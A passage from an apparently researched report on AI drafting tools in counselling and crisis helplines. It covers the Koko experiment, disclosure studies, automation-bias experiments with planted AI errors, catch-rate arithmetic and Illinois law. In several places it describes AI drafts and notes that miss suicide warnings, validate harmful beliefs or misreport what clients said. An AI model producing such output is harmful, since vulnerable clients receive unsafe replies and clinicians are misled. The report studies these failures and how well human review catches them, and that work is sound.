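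Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 80% of counsellors ask about suicide unaided. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, researchers would need roughly 290 counsellors per group if each did one test chat. That is more than the whole Indian crisis line had when it introduced its tool. Giving each counsellor several test chats would reduce that number, and several helplines could run the trial together.

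## How do clients react to AI in their counselling?

People generally dislike the idea of AI in their counselling, and dislike it much more when nobody has told them about it. It is less clear whether this dislike affects how well they do. The best-known dispute concerns Koko, an online service where people support each other. On 6 January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

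### What Koko's users knew

For a few days in October 2022, Koko's peer supporters could ask GPT-3 for a draft reply, then send, edit or reject it. They sent about 30,000 messages this way. In his thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, Morris wrote that these messages received significantly higher ratings than messages people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. But he wrote that the approach stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped write them.

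Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress and told them afterwards. Morris gave a different account in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. He said that the "people" were himself and his team, and that they ended the test because the replies "felt kind of sterile". He also said that Koko had explained the AI to users when they joined, and that each assisted reply carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

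Users may not have learned much from that note. A reposted news report, *ChatGPT used by mental health technology application in an AI experiment* (2023), says recipients saw no explanation of what Koko Bot was. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* gives "Kokobot" as the name of the peer-counselling service itself. A user could easily have thought the note meant the reply had come through the usual channel.

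Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. No ethics board had reviewed the test. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs a digital psychiatry division in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone trying technology beyond standard care should "overly disclose what you're doing", because people seeking peer or emergency support are vulnerable. According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023), Morris replied that users had known and consented, and that they didn't need to know or consent because they had accepted the standard user agreement. The second argument is weak, because someone who accepts general terms to get help hasn't clearly agreed to take part in an experiment.

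The Koko experiment doesn't show that disclosure ruins AI-assisted support, though it is often treated as proof. By Morris's own account, his team were the ones who were disappointed. Recipients who understood the note about the AI rated the messages highly despite knowing, and if they didn't understand it, the ratings show only how people respond to AI they are unaware of. The comparison also wasn't a fair test of the AI's drafts, because supporters could reject the bad ones.

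### Clients who suspect AI when there is none

Some clients ask about AI even when a person has written every word. Shah and colleagues examined 75,777 chats held without AI assistance at the Vandrevala Foundation's crisis line in India between the end of May 2024 and March 2025. A language model flagged 1,157 of them (1.5%) as chats in which the client asked about AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. The helpline introduced its drafting tool that March, so a few of the latest suspicions may have been correct, although the researchers say no chat in the sample involved AI.

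The 1.5% probably understates how many clients had doubts. It leaves out anyone who wondered silently, and the researchers told the model to ignore ambiguous questions such as "Are you real?"

Of the clients who raised the subject, 250 said they wanted a human, two said they wanted AI, ten had mixed feelings, and 895 expressed no clear preference. These figures may overstate the preference for humans, because the clients had contacted a helpline staffed by humans and someone who would be happy with AI has little reason to ask.

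In 601 of the chats, nothing the counsellor did clearly explained the suspicion. In the others, the likely triggers were unanswered questions (231 chats), repetitive replies (188), impersonal replies (161) and long delays (110), sometimes in combination. These counts are rough because human coders labelling the same chats often disagreed about the triggers. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many chats, since 38.5% of the suspicions arose in the first quarter of the conversation.

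A drafting tool could make this better or worse. It may shorten delays, but drafts that follow one template would make replies more repetitive.

The clients who ask about AI may also be those most in need of the service. By a rough calculation from the published counts, suicidal thoughts or intentions appeared in 28% of the chats where clients suspected AI, compared with 16% of all chats. Part of this gap may arise because clients who write more reveal more problems and have more opportunities to ask about AI.

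Counsellors reassured the client in 975 chats and avoided the question in 182.

| What the client did next | After reassurance | After avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 54.8% | 0% |
| Dropped the subject | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| Kept asking | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| Left the chat | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| Became hostile | 1.0% | 4.4% |

Clients left about nine times as often after avoidance, but counsellors chose how to respond, so other differences between the chats could explain part of the gap. In 133 of the 182 chats with avoidance, the coding also recorded a failure to answer the client's questions. Some of these clients may have left because the counsellor had been evasive throughout. In other chats, that second label may only reflect the dodged question about AI. Even so, it seems likely that straight answers kept some clients from leaving.

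### What can a counsellor who uses AI say?

In the Indian study, one counsellor wrote, "I assure you; this is not ai!", which was presumably true. A volunteer who has just sent an AI draft can't honestly write that. "I am a real person" would be accurate, but it would mislead a client who wants to know where the words came from.

If the woman who gave away her dog asks whether she is talking to a bot, an honest answer might be, "I'm a person, and I've read everything you've told me. I sometimes use software that suggests wording, but I decide what to send. I can write to you without it if you prefer." Each sentence has to be true. A volunteer who approves drafts after a glance can't claim to have read everything, and shouldn't offer to work without the tool unless the service allows it.

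The Indian data can't show whether this answer would calm clients as well as a flat denial does. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) cites a slightly encouraging earlier study, in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when assured that humans would still make the final decision.

### How people rate disclosed and hidden AI

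Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports on a vignette study that Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell published in August 2026. They described five therapy scenarios to 201 adults and asked how acceptable they would find each one, on a scale from 1 to 7. In four of the scenarios, the therapist used AI to help with what they said or wrote to the client.

| Scenario | Acceptability |
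|---|---|
| No AI | 6.57 |
| Disclosed AI, text chat | 3.68 |
| Disclosed AI, live telehealth session | 3.48 |
| Hidden AI, live telehealth session | 1.92 |
| Hidden AI, text chat | 1.77 |

Willingness to continue therapy followed a similar pattern. Disclosure helps but recovers less than half of the loss. Shaw and Bell conclude that transparency "may be necessary but insufficient". People familiar with therapy chatbots minded disclosed AI use slightly less.

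These scores probably overstate how much clients would object to AI in practice. The participants came from the general public and lost nothing by rejecting AI in an imaginary therapy. A person who has waited months for an appointment, or who already trusts their therapist, might be much more accepting. Participants also had to know about the hidden AI to rate it, so its low scores reflect how people expect to feel on discovering it and don't apply to clients who never find out.

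### The same message under another label

Other experiments keep the message the same and change only its stated author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine such studies with 6,282 people. Participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by AI. They rated a reply as more empathic and supportive when they were told a human had written it.

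Even when replies were labelled as human, participants who suspected, without prompting from the researchers, that AI had helped gave lower ratings. A service that doesn't disclose its use of AI may therefore still be rated lower, because clients may guess. However, a reply that felt cold could also have led people to suspect AI, rather than the suspicion lowering their ratings.

Reis and colleagues came closest to testing how people react when told that a professional used AI to draft a reply. They showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and attributed it to a physician, to AI, or to a physician working with AI. In the first of two experiments, the joint label lowered ratings of empathy and reliability by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as the AI label did. In the second, people were also less willing to follow advice when they believed AI was involved.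 Adding a physician to the AI label made no detectable difference in either experiment. The effects were small, and participants were imagining someone else's question and reading a single answer to it.

The AI label seems to matter most when a message expresses care. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) offers a reason: readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. A kind reply is normally a sign that someone took trouble over the client, and an AI label makes this less certain. Rubin and colleagues found that replies emphasising shared feeling and care accounted for most of the penalty. In Reis and colleagues' study, the label didn't affect how easy participants found the advice to understand. Clients would probably mind AI less in a list of local services than in a sentence about their grief.

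Better wording can make up for the effect of labelling a message as AI-written. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in *AI can help people feel heard* that AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did, but that this effect was weaker when recipients believed AI had written them. When the messages were labelled accurately, both kinds made recipients feel about equally heard, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

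*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared answers to medical questions and found that participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot text they believed a physician had written. Services that care only about ratings therefore have an incentive to use AI and hide it from clients.

Not every experiment finds a penalty for labelling advice as AI-written. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that people preferred AI-written relationship advice whatever the label said. But 31% of participants failed a check of whether they remembered the task, and the researchers suspect that the label was too easy to overlook. Clients in a real service might also overlook a brief notice.

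In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether each reply came from a human or an AI, and were always told the truth about the source. They chose humans more often, but rated the replies higher when they chose AI. The AI ratings came disproportionately from people willing to try AI, so they don't show that everyone else is mistaken about what they want.

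### When clients find out later

Al-Sibai, in *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*, summarises 2025 reports, first published by MIT Technology Review, that some therapists used ChatGPT without telling clients, in some cases to write emails and messages. One client said of a therapist, "He was taking what I was saying and putting it into ChatGPT."

This goes further than getting help with wording, because the therapist was passing on what the client said in confidence and the client had no chance to object. We can't tell from these reports how common the practice is, since cases become known only when a client finds out and complains. Surveys such as the one by Blease and colleagues count how many therapists have used ChatGPT, but not how many hid it.

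Crisis Text Line, a helpline in the United States, faced scrutiny over AI even though it had disclosed its data sharing. It gave anonymised conversations to Loris.ai, a company that used them to develop software for customer-service agents. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the helpline sent its terms in an automatic reply to everyone's first text and treated texters as having consented to them. The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line responds to scrutiny over sharing data with for-profit* says the disclosure was 50 paragraphs long. Truth or Fiction notes that the helpline's blog had also described the arrangement since March 2018.

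Few people seem to have noticed that the helpline was sharing data with Loris until Politico reported on it in January 2022. Within days the helpline ended the arrangement, asked Loris to delete the data, and said the company had not accessed any since early 2020. Board member danah boyd wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that "we were wrong to share texter data".

One objection to Crisis Text Line's data sharing was that people in crisis hadn't really consented. The WIRED essay *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks whether a person would keep texting if the first reply told them plainly that the conversation would help build a customer-support tool. This is a good test of any disclosure, because if a plain statement would drive people away, they probably accept the long version only because they don't read it.

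EPIC (2022), a privacy group, went further and argued that commercial research on crisis messages is unethical however thoroughly a service removes personal details, so clearer terms of service wouldn't answer its objection.

Loris's software never wrote to the helpline's clients, so the case provides little evidence about how people feel about AI drafts. But developers also train drafting tools, such as Sahar's CARE, on clients' conversations. An honest explanation of such a tool should therefore cover what happens to the client's words as well as who writes the reply.

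### Should counsellors tell clients?

Apart from any legal duty, the basic argument for disclosing AI use is that clients can't refuse something they don't know about. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, say that patients are entitled to "meaningful disclosure" and a genuine opportunity to decline. Their report comes from a work group of psychologists and isn't official American Psychological Association policy.

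A second argument is that hiding AI damages trust more than disclosing it. This is true if the client finds out, but on its own it doesn't make disclosure the better policy. Suppose that a client who never finds out is as content as one whose therapist uses no AI. Using Shaw and Bell's scores for text chat, hiding AI and disclosing it would give the same average acceptability when:

chance of discovery = 2.89 / 4.80 = 0.60

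Here 2.89 is the loss from disclosed AI and 4.80 is the loss when clients discover hidden AI. A service that expected fewer than 60% of clients to find out would get better average scores by not telling them. The calculation leaves out the harm to other clients' trust when a case reaches the news. It also leaves out clients who ask directly, forcing the counsellor to admit it, lie or avoid the question. Even so, it shows why the case for disclosure has to rest mainly on the client's right to decide, and only partly on satisfaction.

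The case against disclosure is that clients who value a message less may get less from it, and that someone in crisis may leave. The best check on the first concern is the Swedish trial of feedback in internet-based CBT, which varied the stated source of the feedback independently of the true one. Hlynsson and colleagues found that, at the end of treatment, clients told their feedback came from AI scored 0.73 points lower on social anxiety (slightly better) than those told it came from a human. The interval ran from 5.52 points lower to 4.06 points higher, so the label may have made no difference, but the trial can't rule out an important effect in either direction.

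Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study in which people with social anxiety took an antidepressant, but some were told that it was an "active placebo". Those people responded less than a third as often as people who knew what they were taking. This suggests that patients' beliefs about a treatment can matter in this disorder, so a label on weekly feedback might also have an effect, although it may be much weaker than that of a label on a drug.

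Many of the Swedish clients don't seem to have felt strongly about whether their feedback came from a human or AI. Before treatment, 49% preferred human feedback, 37% had no preference and 13% preferred AI. When the researchers later offered to reveal the source, only about 20% wanted to know. The others may have been indifferent, or some may have stopped paying attention, since nearly half of the clients who received feedback hadn't completed the final questionnaire.

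The trial doesn't justify therapists using AI without telling their clients, because its participants had accepted beforehand that AI might be involved, and clients who aren't told have no chance to do that.

For written therapy, the evidence favours telling clients about the AI, since they have time to consider the information and the drawbacks appear modest. The decision is harder for crisis chats. Someone who is thinking about suicide may be unable to weigh up the use of a drafting tool, and a notice that makes them leave could do more harm than the tool would. But saying nothing is also risky, because some clients will ask, and many of those who got an evasive answer in India left. A short sentence before the chat begins seems better than silence or 50 paragraphs, though a service should test whether it puts people off.

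Disclosure also doesn't have to cover every use of software. Few clients would expect to hear about a spelling checker, and most would probably accept a counsellor asking a supervisor for advice. But many would want to know about a tool that writes the sympathetic sentences or sends their words to an outside company. If some then decline it, the service needs counsellors who can still write a good reply unaided.

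## How often does the human catch a wrong suggestion?

No published study appears to have planted errors in AI suggestions to counsellors and counted how many the counsellors caught. In the closest experiment, doctors were given AI-drafted replies to patients, and each planted error was missed by at least 65% of the doctors. In experiments on diagnosis, over-reliance on AI ranged from very little to severe.

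Some mental health research addresses this question indirectly. Sim and colleagues had mental health professionals judge what peer supporters wrote with AI suggestions. The professionals repeatedly found that the supporters had missed signs of distress or given advice too early. But the supporters might have made the same mistakes without AI, and nobody counted how many bad suggestions they rejected.

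*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports how well people find faults in a mental health chatbot's replies when that is their only task. Individual annotators had an F1 score of 0.536. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real faults a person finds with the share of their flags that are correct, so someone who finds half the faults and is right about half of their flags scores 0.5. Part of the low score probably reflects disagreement about what counts as an omission. Still, a volunteer with three open chats has less time to look for faults than an annotator.

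### What there is to miss

An error of commission can be as ordinary as sending a badly timed tip. Suppose a client writes, "We buried my sister on Friday and I'm back at work today." The AI's draft gives half a sentence of sympathy, then suggests a breathing exercise and a list of small pleasant activities, and the counsellor sends it. Nothing in the message is false, and the tips might be useful in a month, but they come too early because the client has barely begun to talk.

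The two kinds of error overlap in the case of the woman who gave away her dog. A volunteer who sends the AI's draft about getting some rest acts on bad advice, and also fails to ask about suicide because the draft doesn't mention it.

Both faults are plausible in current tools. *PeerPen* notes that AI replies can sound empathetic and still be unsafe, particularly when the system misreads how serious a disclosure is. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models can respond appropriately to an explicit crisis but often give formulaic replies or validate harmful beliefs. Drafts for doctors have similar gaps. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 patient messages, in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

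AI-written session notes can also misreport what a client said. Suppose a client says, "My mum used to threaten to kill herself whenever I went out," and the AI writes, "Client reports a history of suicidal threats." If the counsellor signs the note, that is an error of commission, and the next clinician will plan around a risk the client never described. The note could also leave out a sign of real risk, such as a remark about saving up tablets.

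van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews of note-taking tools in health care that found omissions, statements attributed to the wrong person and subtle inventions. None of the tools was consistently free of errors. Steigerwald and colleagues received similar complaints about CAIA's case summaries.

Notes are also awkward to check because listening to the recording takes as long as the session did. In practice, the counsellor compares the note with their memory. Van Zyl suspects that psychologists who only edit AI notes will gradually remember less about their cases, which would weaken the check, but this argument draws mostly on research from outside psychology.

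### Doctors who checked AI-drafted messages

The experiment most like a counsellor's work appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
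- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- no recognition of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child

Only one doctor corrected all four. In the last case, the draft treated the child's symptoms as a stomach bug, and five of the 20 doctors noticed the problem. Like the draft about the dog, it was a plausible reply that overlooked an emergency. Errors of omission may be harder to spot, but at least 13 doctors also missed the misspelled medicine, which was visible on the screen.

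Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. This is a problem for using edit rates, such as those from the Indian helpline, to measure oversight, because a counsellor can improve a draft's tone without noticing that it misses the point.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant.

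The study has no group that answered the same messages without AI, so some of these doctors might have missed the child's ketoacidosis anyway. They also knew that no real patient would read their replies, so doctors may check more carefully in routine care. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading. In the examples given, they kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive changes. This is reassuring about doctors' effort, but it doesn't show how many errors remained.

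Convenience probably also affects how often people correct wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took more effort. With drafting tools, correcting takes more effort than accepting, because sending a draft takes one click and replacing it means writing a new one.

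### When the AI gets a judgement wrong

Many more experiments test advice on a diagnosis or treatment. An early one in mental health predates today's language models. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Recommendations from software didn't improve their choices overall, and wrong recommendations with a simple explanation led to worse choices than they made unaided.

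*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without.

| Correct decisions | No AI | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 13 of 20 (65.0%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
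| Training completed | 15 of 22 (68.2%) | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | 4 of 6 (66.7%) |
| Everyone | 28 of 42 (66.7%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

The fall from 62.5% to 40.0% looks like over-reliance, which is how Leroy and colleagues interpret it, but the 40.0% comes from ten decisions about two children, whose cases may have been harder. The contrast between trainees and trained clinicians is statistically significant and fits other research, but four trainee decisions are too few to estimate its size. Participants were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

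In one of the two cases, the software wrongly suggested that the child did not have autism, although the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child did. Four of the six people who saw this suggestion got the case wrong, but so did three of the six who worked without AI. People evidently overlook plain statements in long records even without a misleading suggestion.

Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,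 compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

That difference is an average over all six cases. If the three untouched cases were unaffected, the loss on the faulty ones was roughly 28 points. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may still have reduced the damage.

People can also distrust advice and follow it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 people, mostly nurses, each saw 21 AI recommendations, of which 11 were wrong. Participants trusted the wrong ones about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. After every case they learned whether the AI had been right, so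 they had ample warning that it was unreliable. However, many of the nurses may not have been used to making diagnoses, and the researchers recruited everyone through a paid online panel without checking their credentials.

Sánchez reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

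The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of these readings came with a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals that measured accuracy without advice as a baseline, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

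The source of the advice may matter less than the term "automation bias" implies. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. A volunteer might follow a supervisor's bad suggestion as readily as an AI tool's. Unlike a supervisor, though, one drafting tool can make the same mistake with hundreds of volunteers on the same night.

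In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, software wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of the doctors' attitude to AI or how reliable they thought it was. Keeping AI enthusiasts away from the review would therefore not be enough to prevent such errors.

### When no warning appears

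A risk score that fails to flag a risk can mislead a counsellor as much as a bad draft. The best evidence on this is a small eye-tracking study of breast screening in the NHS, also reviewed by Sánchez. Ten readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers typically found 71% without the AI and 39% with it, which is a direct measure of omission. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening.

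A crisis volunteer might likewise read a chat less closely if the AI hasn't flagged it. Unlike a radiologist, a volunteer at an anonymous service such as Sahar may never learn that the AI should have flagged it.

Institutions can also fail to notice errors. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. In that evaluation, which covered more than 38,000 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez observes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how the system performs across a population. A helpline that relies on its volunteers to notice that a suicide flag performs poorly would have the same difficulty.

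### Reviewers who mostly held their ground

Some experiments have found less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the share of wrong advice that experts followed must be higher. Experts switched from a wrong judgement to correct advice only 29 times, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

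In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong AI advice misled medical students overall but not the most experienced doctors. On the study's index of automation bias, where a score above 1 means people were misled overall, students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. These doctors were also better than the students at letting correct advice change their minds, so they weren't simply ignoring the AI.

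Some doctors trust AI too little. In a trial that Sánchez reviewed, doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why, but some doctors may have prompted the model poorly, and others may have dismissed good advice that contradicted their first impression. A counsellor who deletes an AI's well-judged question about suicide would be making this second kind of mistake.

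People can over-rely on AI and still perform better with it overall. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 87 that compared people working with and without AI, 76 had results that favoured AI assistance. A tool that is usually right can raise average accuracy and still mislead people when it is wrong. Only 11 of the 140 studies covered documentation and administrative work, where people review and sign off what the AI produces, and few tested safety or accountability directly.

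The pathology experts had to give their own estimate before they saw the AI's. This may be one reason they stuck to their own judgement, although no comparison group saw the AI's estimate first. Counsellors with a drafting tool usually see the AI's reply before writing anything. Many are also volunteers with a few months' experience, so they are closer to the medical students and trainees than to the specialists. I therefore expect their catch rate to be nearer the bottom of the range than the top, at least for errors that take clinical judgement to spot.

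### What the catch rate means for 1,000 drafts

An invented example shows how much depends on the catch rate. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts and 2% of them contain an error serious enough to matter:

errors sent = drafts × share wrong × (1 − catch rate)

| | Counsellors catch 80% | Counsellors catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 20 |
| Stopped | 16 | 8 |
| Sent to clients | 4 | 12 |

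Halving the catch rate triples the number of clients who receive a bad message. The lower rate isn't especially pessimistic, since at most 35% of the doctors caught any given error in their drafts.

Whether 12 serious errors in 1,000 messages is a lot depends on how often counsellors make such errors without AI, which nobody seems to have measured. Counsellors who write every reply themselves would do better than the weak reviewers only if fewer than 1.2% of their messages contained a serious error, and better than the strong reviewers only if fewer than 0.4% did. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of adult outpatients in the United States experience a diagnostic error. Diagnosing a patient is very different from writing a chat message, so this is not an estimate for counselling, but it does show that professionals also make errors without AI. If counsellors made serious errors at the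 same rate, 50 in 1,000 replies would be bad, and even poorly checked AI would do much better.

A service could make fewer errors overall with AI and still make more in replies to the clients in most danger. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drafts answer messages that hint at suicide, and 15 of the 20 wrong drafts are among them. With a 40% catch rate, nine of those clients get a reply that misses the hint. A good volunteer working alone who overlooks one hint in 20 would miss five.

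Counsellors may also reject correct drafts. If they did so as often as Choudhury and colleagues' participants rejected correct recommendations, they would discard about 161 of the 980 correct drafts. Rewriting these would take time, and some of the new versions would contain errors.

If a model makes fewer mistakes, harm to clients won't necessarily fall by as much. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) argues that as AI gets more accurate, reviewing it turns into watching for rare errors, which people do badly. Its arguments draw on experience of running an AI coaching tool and support a system in which clinicians review only selected conversations, so there is an incentive to find fault with full review. But the concern is reasonable. Suppose the share of wrong drafts falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the catch rate drops from 80% to 40% because counsellors see so few errors. For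 every 1,000 drafts, three wrong messages would then reach clients instead of four, although the model makes only a quarter as many mistakes.

The experiments can't show how far vigilance would fall when errors are rare, because their error rates were high. About 22% of the doctors' drafts were wrong, as were 30% of the mammography suggestions after the first ten and just over half of Choudhury and colleagues' recommendations. Counsellors who see one bad draft in 50 may catch a smaller share of the errors, though having a real client may make them more careful.

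### What it means when a reviewer changes nothing

The psychologist who reviewed the AI drafts in the Swedish trial by Hlynsson and colleagues changed none of them. Some arithmetic shows why this alone can't tell us whether the drafts were good or the review was weak. If the psychologist changed every error they noticed, then:

chance of no changes = (1 − share wrong × catch rate)^number of drafts

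The paper doesn't give the number of drafts. It was below 800, and some clients dropped out, so 600 is a guess. With 600 drafts, the chance that a psychologist changes none of them falls below 5% once the share of drafts that are wrong, multiplied by the share of errors caught, exceeds about 0.5%. A psychologist who catches 80% of errors would therefore be likely to change at least one draft if more than about 0.6% of them, or roughly four, were wrong. For one who catches only 10%, the threshold is about 5%, or 30 drafts, and if none were changed, all 30 would have gone to clients with their errors.

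Most of the drafts were probably sound. The model had a narrow task, commenting on homework from a set programme, and the trial excluded people at significant risk of suicide. In the Danish experiment by Lamm and colleagues, clinicians rated unedited replies from an older model about as highly as replies from psychologists.

But some of the clinicians in that experiment also called the AI replies generic and too unchallenging. An attentive psychologist might be expected to improve at least one message in several hundred, if only by mentioning a detail from a client's homework. The psychologist may have noticed such weaknesses and decided that adequate messages could go out unchanged. That would be a defensible policy for a busy service, and it would make the review only a safety check. We still wouldn't know how well the check worked, because there may have been nothing dangerous to catch.

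A fairly inexpensive study could investigate this. Independent clinicians could estimate the share of messages with errors by rereading them next to the homework they answered. To estimate how often the reviewer catches errors, researchers could add faulty drafts to a later batch, with a second person ready to stop any that the reviewer approved. They could also record how long each approval took, since ten seconds is too short to read a client's homework and a full page of feedback. The same psychologist could also review some of the students' feedback without knowing who wrote it. If they left all of that unchanged as well, the lack of changes to the AI's drafts would reflect the psychologist's threshold for making changes more than the quality of the AI's writing.

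## What do laws and professional rules allow?

US states that regulate AI in therapy generally let licensed professionals use it for paperwork, and some also let them use it to plan treatment if they approve the result. It is much less clear whether a therapist may send a client an AI-drafted reply. Lawmakers wrote these statutes mainly to stop chatbots from replacing therapists, and the statutes rarely address tools whose output reaches clients through a therapist.

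### Illinois as an example

Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025. Its rules for AI tasks depend on how close each task comes to treatment.

| What the AI does | Rule for a licensed professional |
|---|---|
| Schedules appointments, handles billing, drafts messages about logistics | Allowed |
| Prepares therapy notes, finds outside services | Allowed, with written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
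| Tracks progress or trends in anonymised data | Allowed, subject to professional review |
| Generates therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans | Forbidden without review and approval |
| Makes independent therapeutic decisions | Forbidden |
| Communicates directly with clients in a therapeutic way | Forbidden |
| Detects emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

The professional keeps full responsibility for the tool's output and its use of data. The Act doesn't define "review and approval", so a therapist who skims a treatment plan without checking it against the case history could still claim to comply.

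The Act doesn't mention drafting tools either. Suppose a licensed counsellor in Chicago uses one to answer the woman who gave away her dog. The counsellor reads the draft and sends it, so arguably the AI never communicates directly with the woman. But the Act permits AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and supplementary support can't involve therapeutic communication. That term covers written messages, including those "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy", and the draft fits that description.

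The Act specifically allows AI to draft messages about logistics as long as they contain no therapeutic advice. This suggests that other AI drafts are not allowed, even if the counsellor reads them carefully. A regulator or court could decide otherwise. One argument for allowing them is that the Act lets professionals approve AI treatment plans, which matter more than a single message.

Suicide-risk flags are also legally doubtful. The ban on detecting mental states has no exception for human review, so it may cover a program that scores messages for suicidal thoughts, even if the score only prompts a counsellor to ask the client about them. The permission to analyse anonymised data doesn't cover forecasts about individual clients, like those in the Swedish and English trials.

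The consent rule is clearer. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the professional must tell the client in writing that they will use it and for what purpose. The client must agree in writing and can later withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, so the user agreement that Koko's co-founder relied on would not be enough. Because the rule covers only recorded or transcribed sessions, a therapist who types their own recollections into a language model and asks for a treatment plan doesn't need consent under this Act, although confidentiality law still applies.

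The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

The Act exempts peer support, which it defines as encouragement and guidance, without clinical intervention, from people with lived experience of mental health conditions or addiction recovery. A TalkLife supporter with such experience could therefore send AI drafts without breaking the Act. The exemption doesn't cover crisis volunteers without lived experience. The Act allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, which it defines to include services that "improve" a person's mental health. Read literally, this could outlaw volunteer crisis lines with or without AI, though lawmakers almost certainly didn't intend that.

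### How seven other states compare

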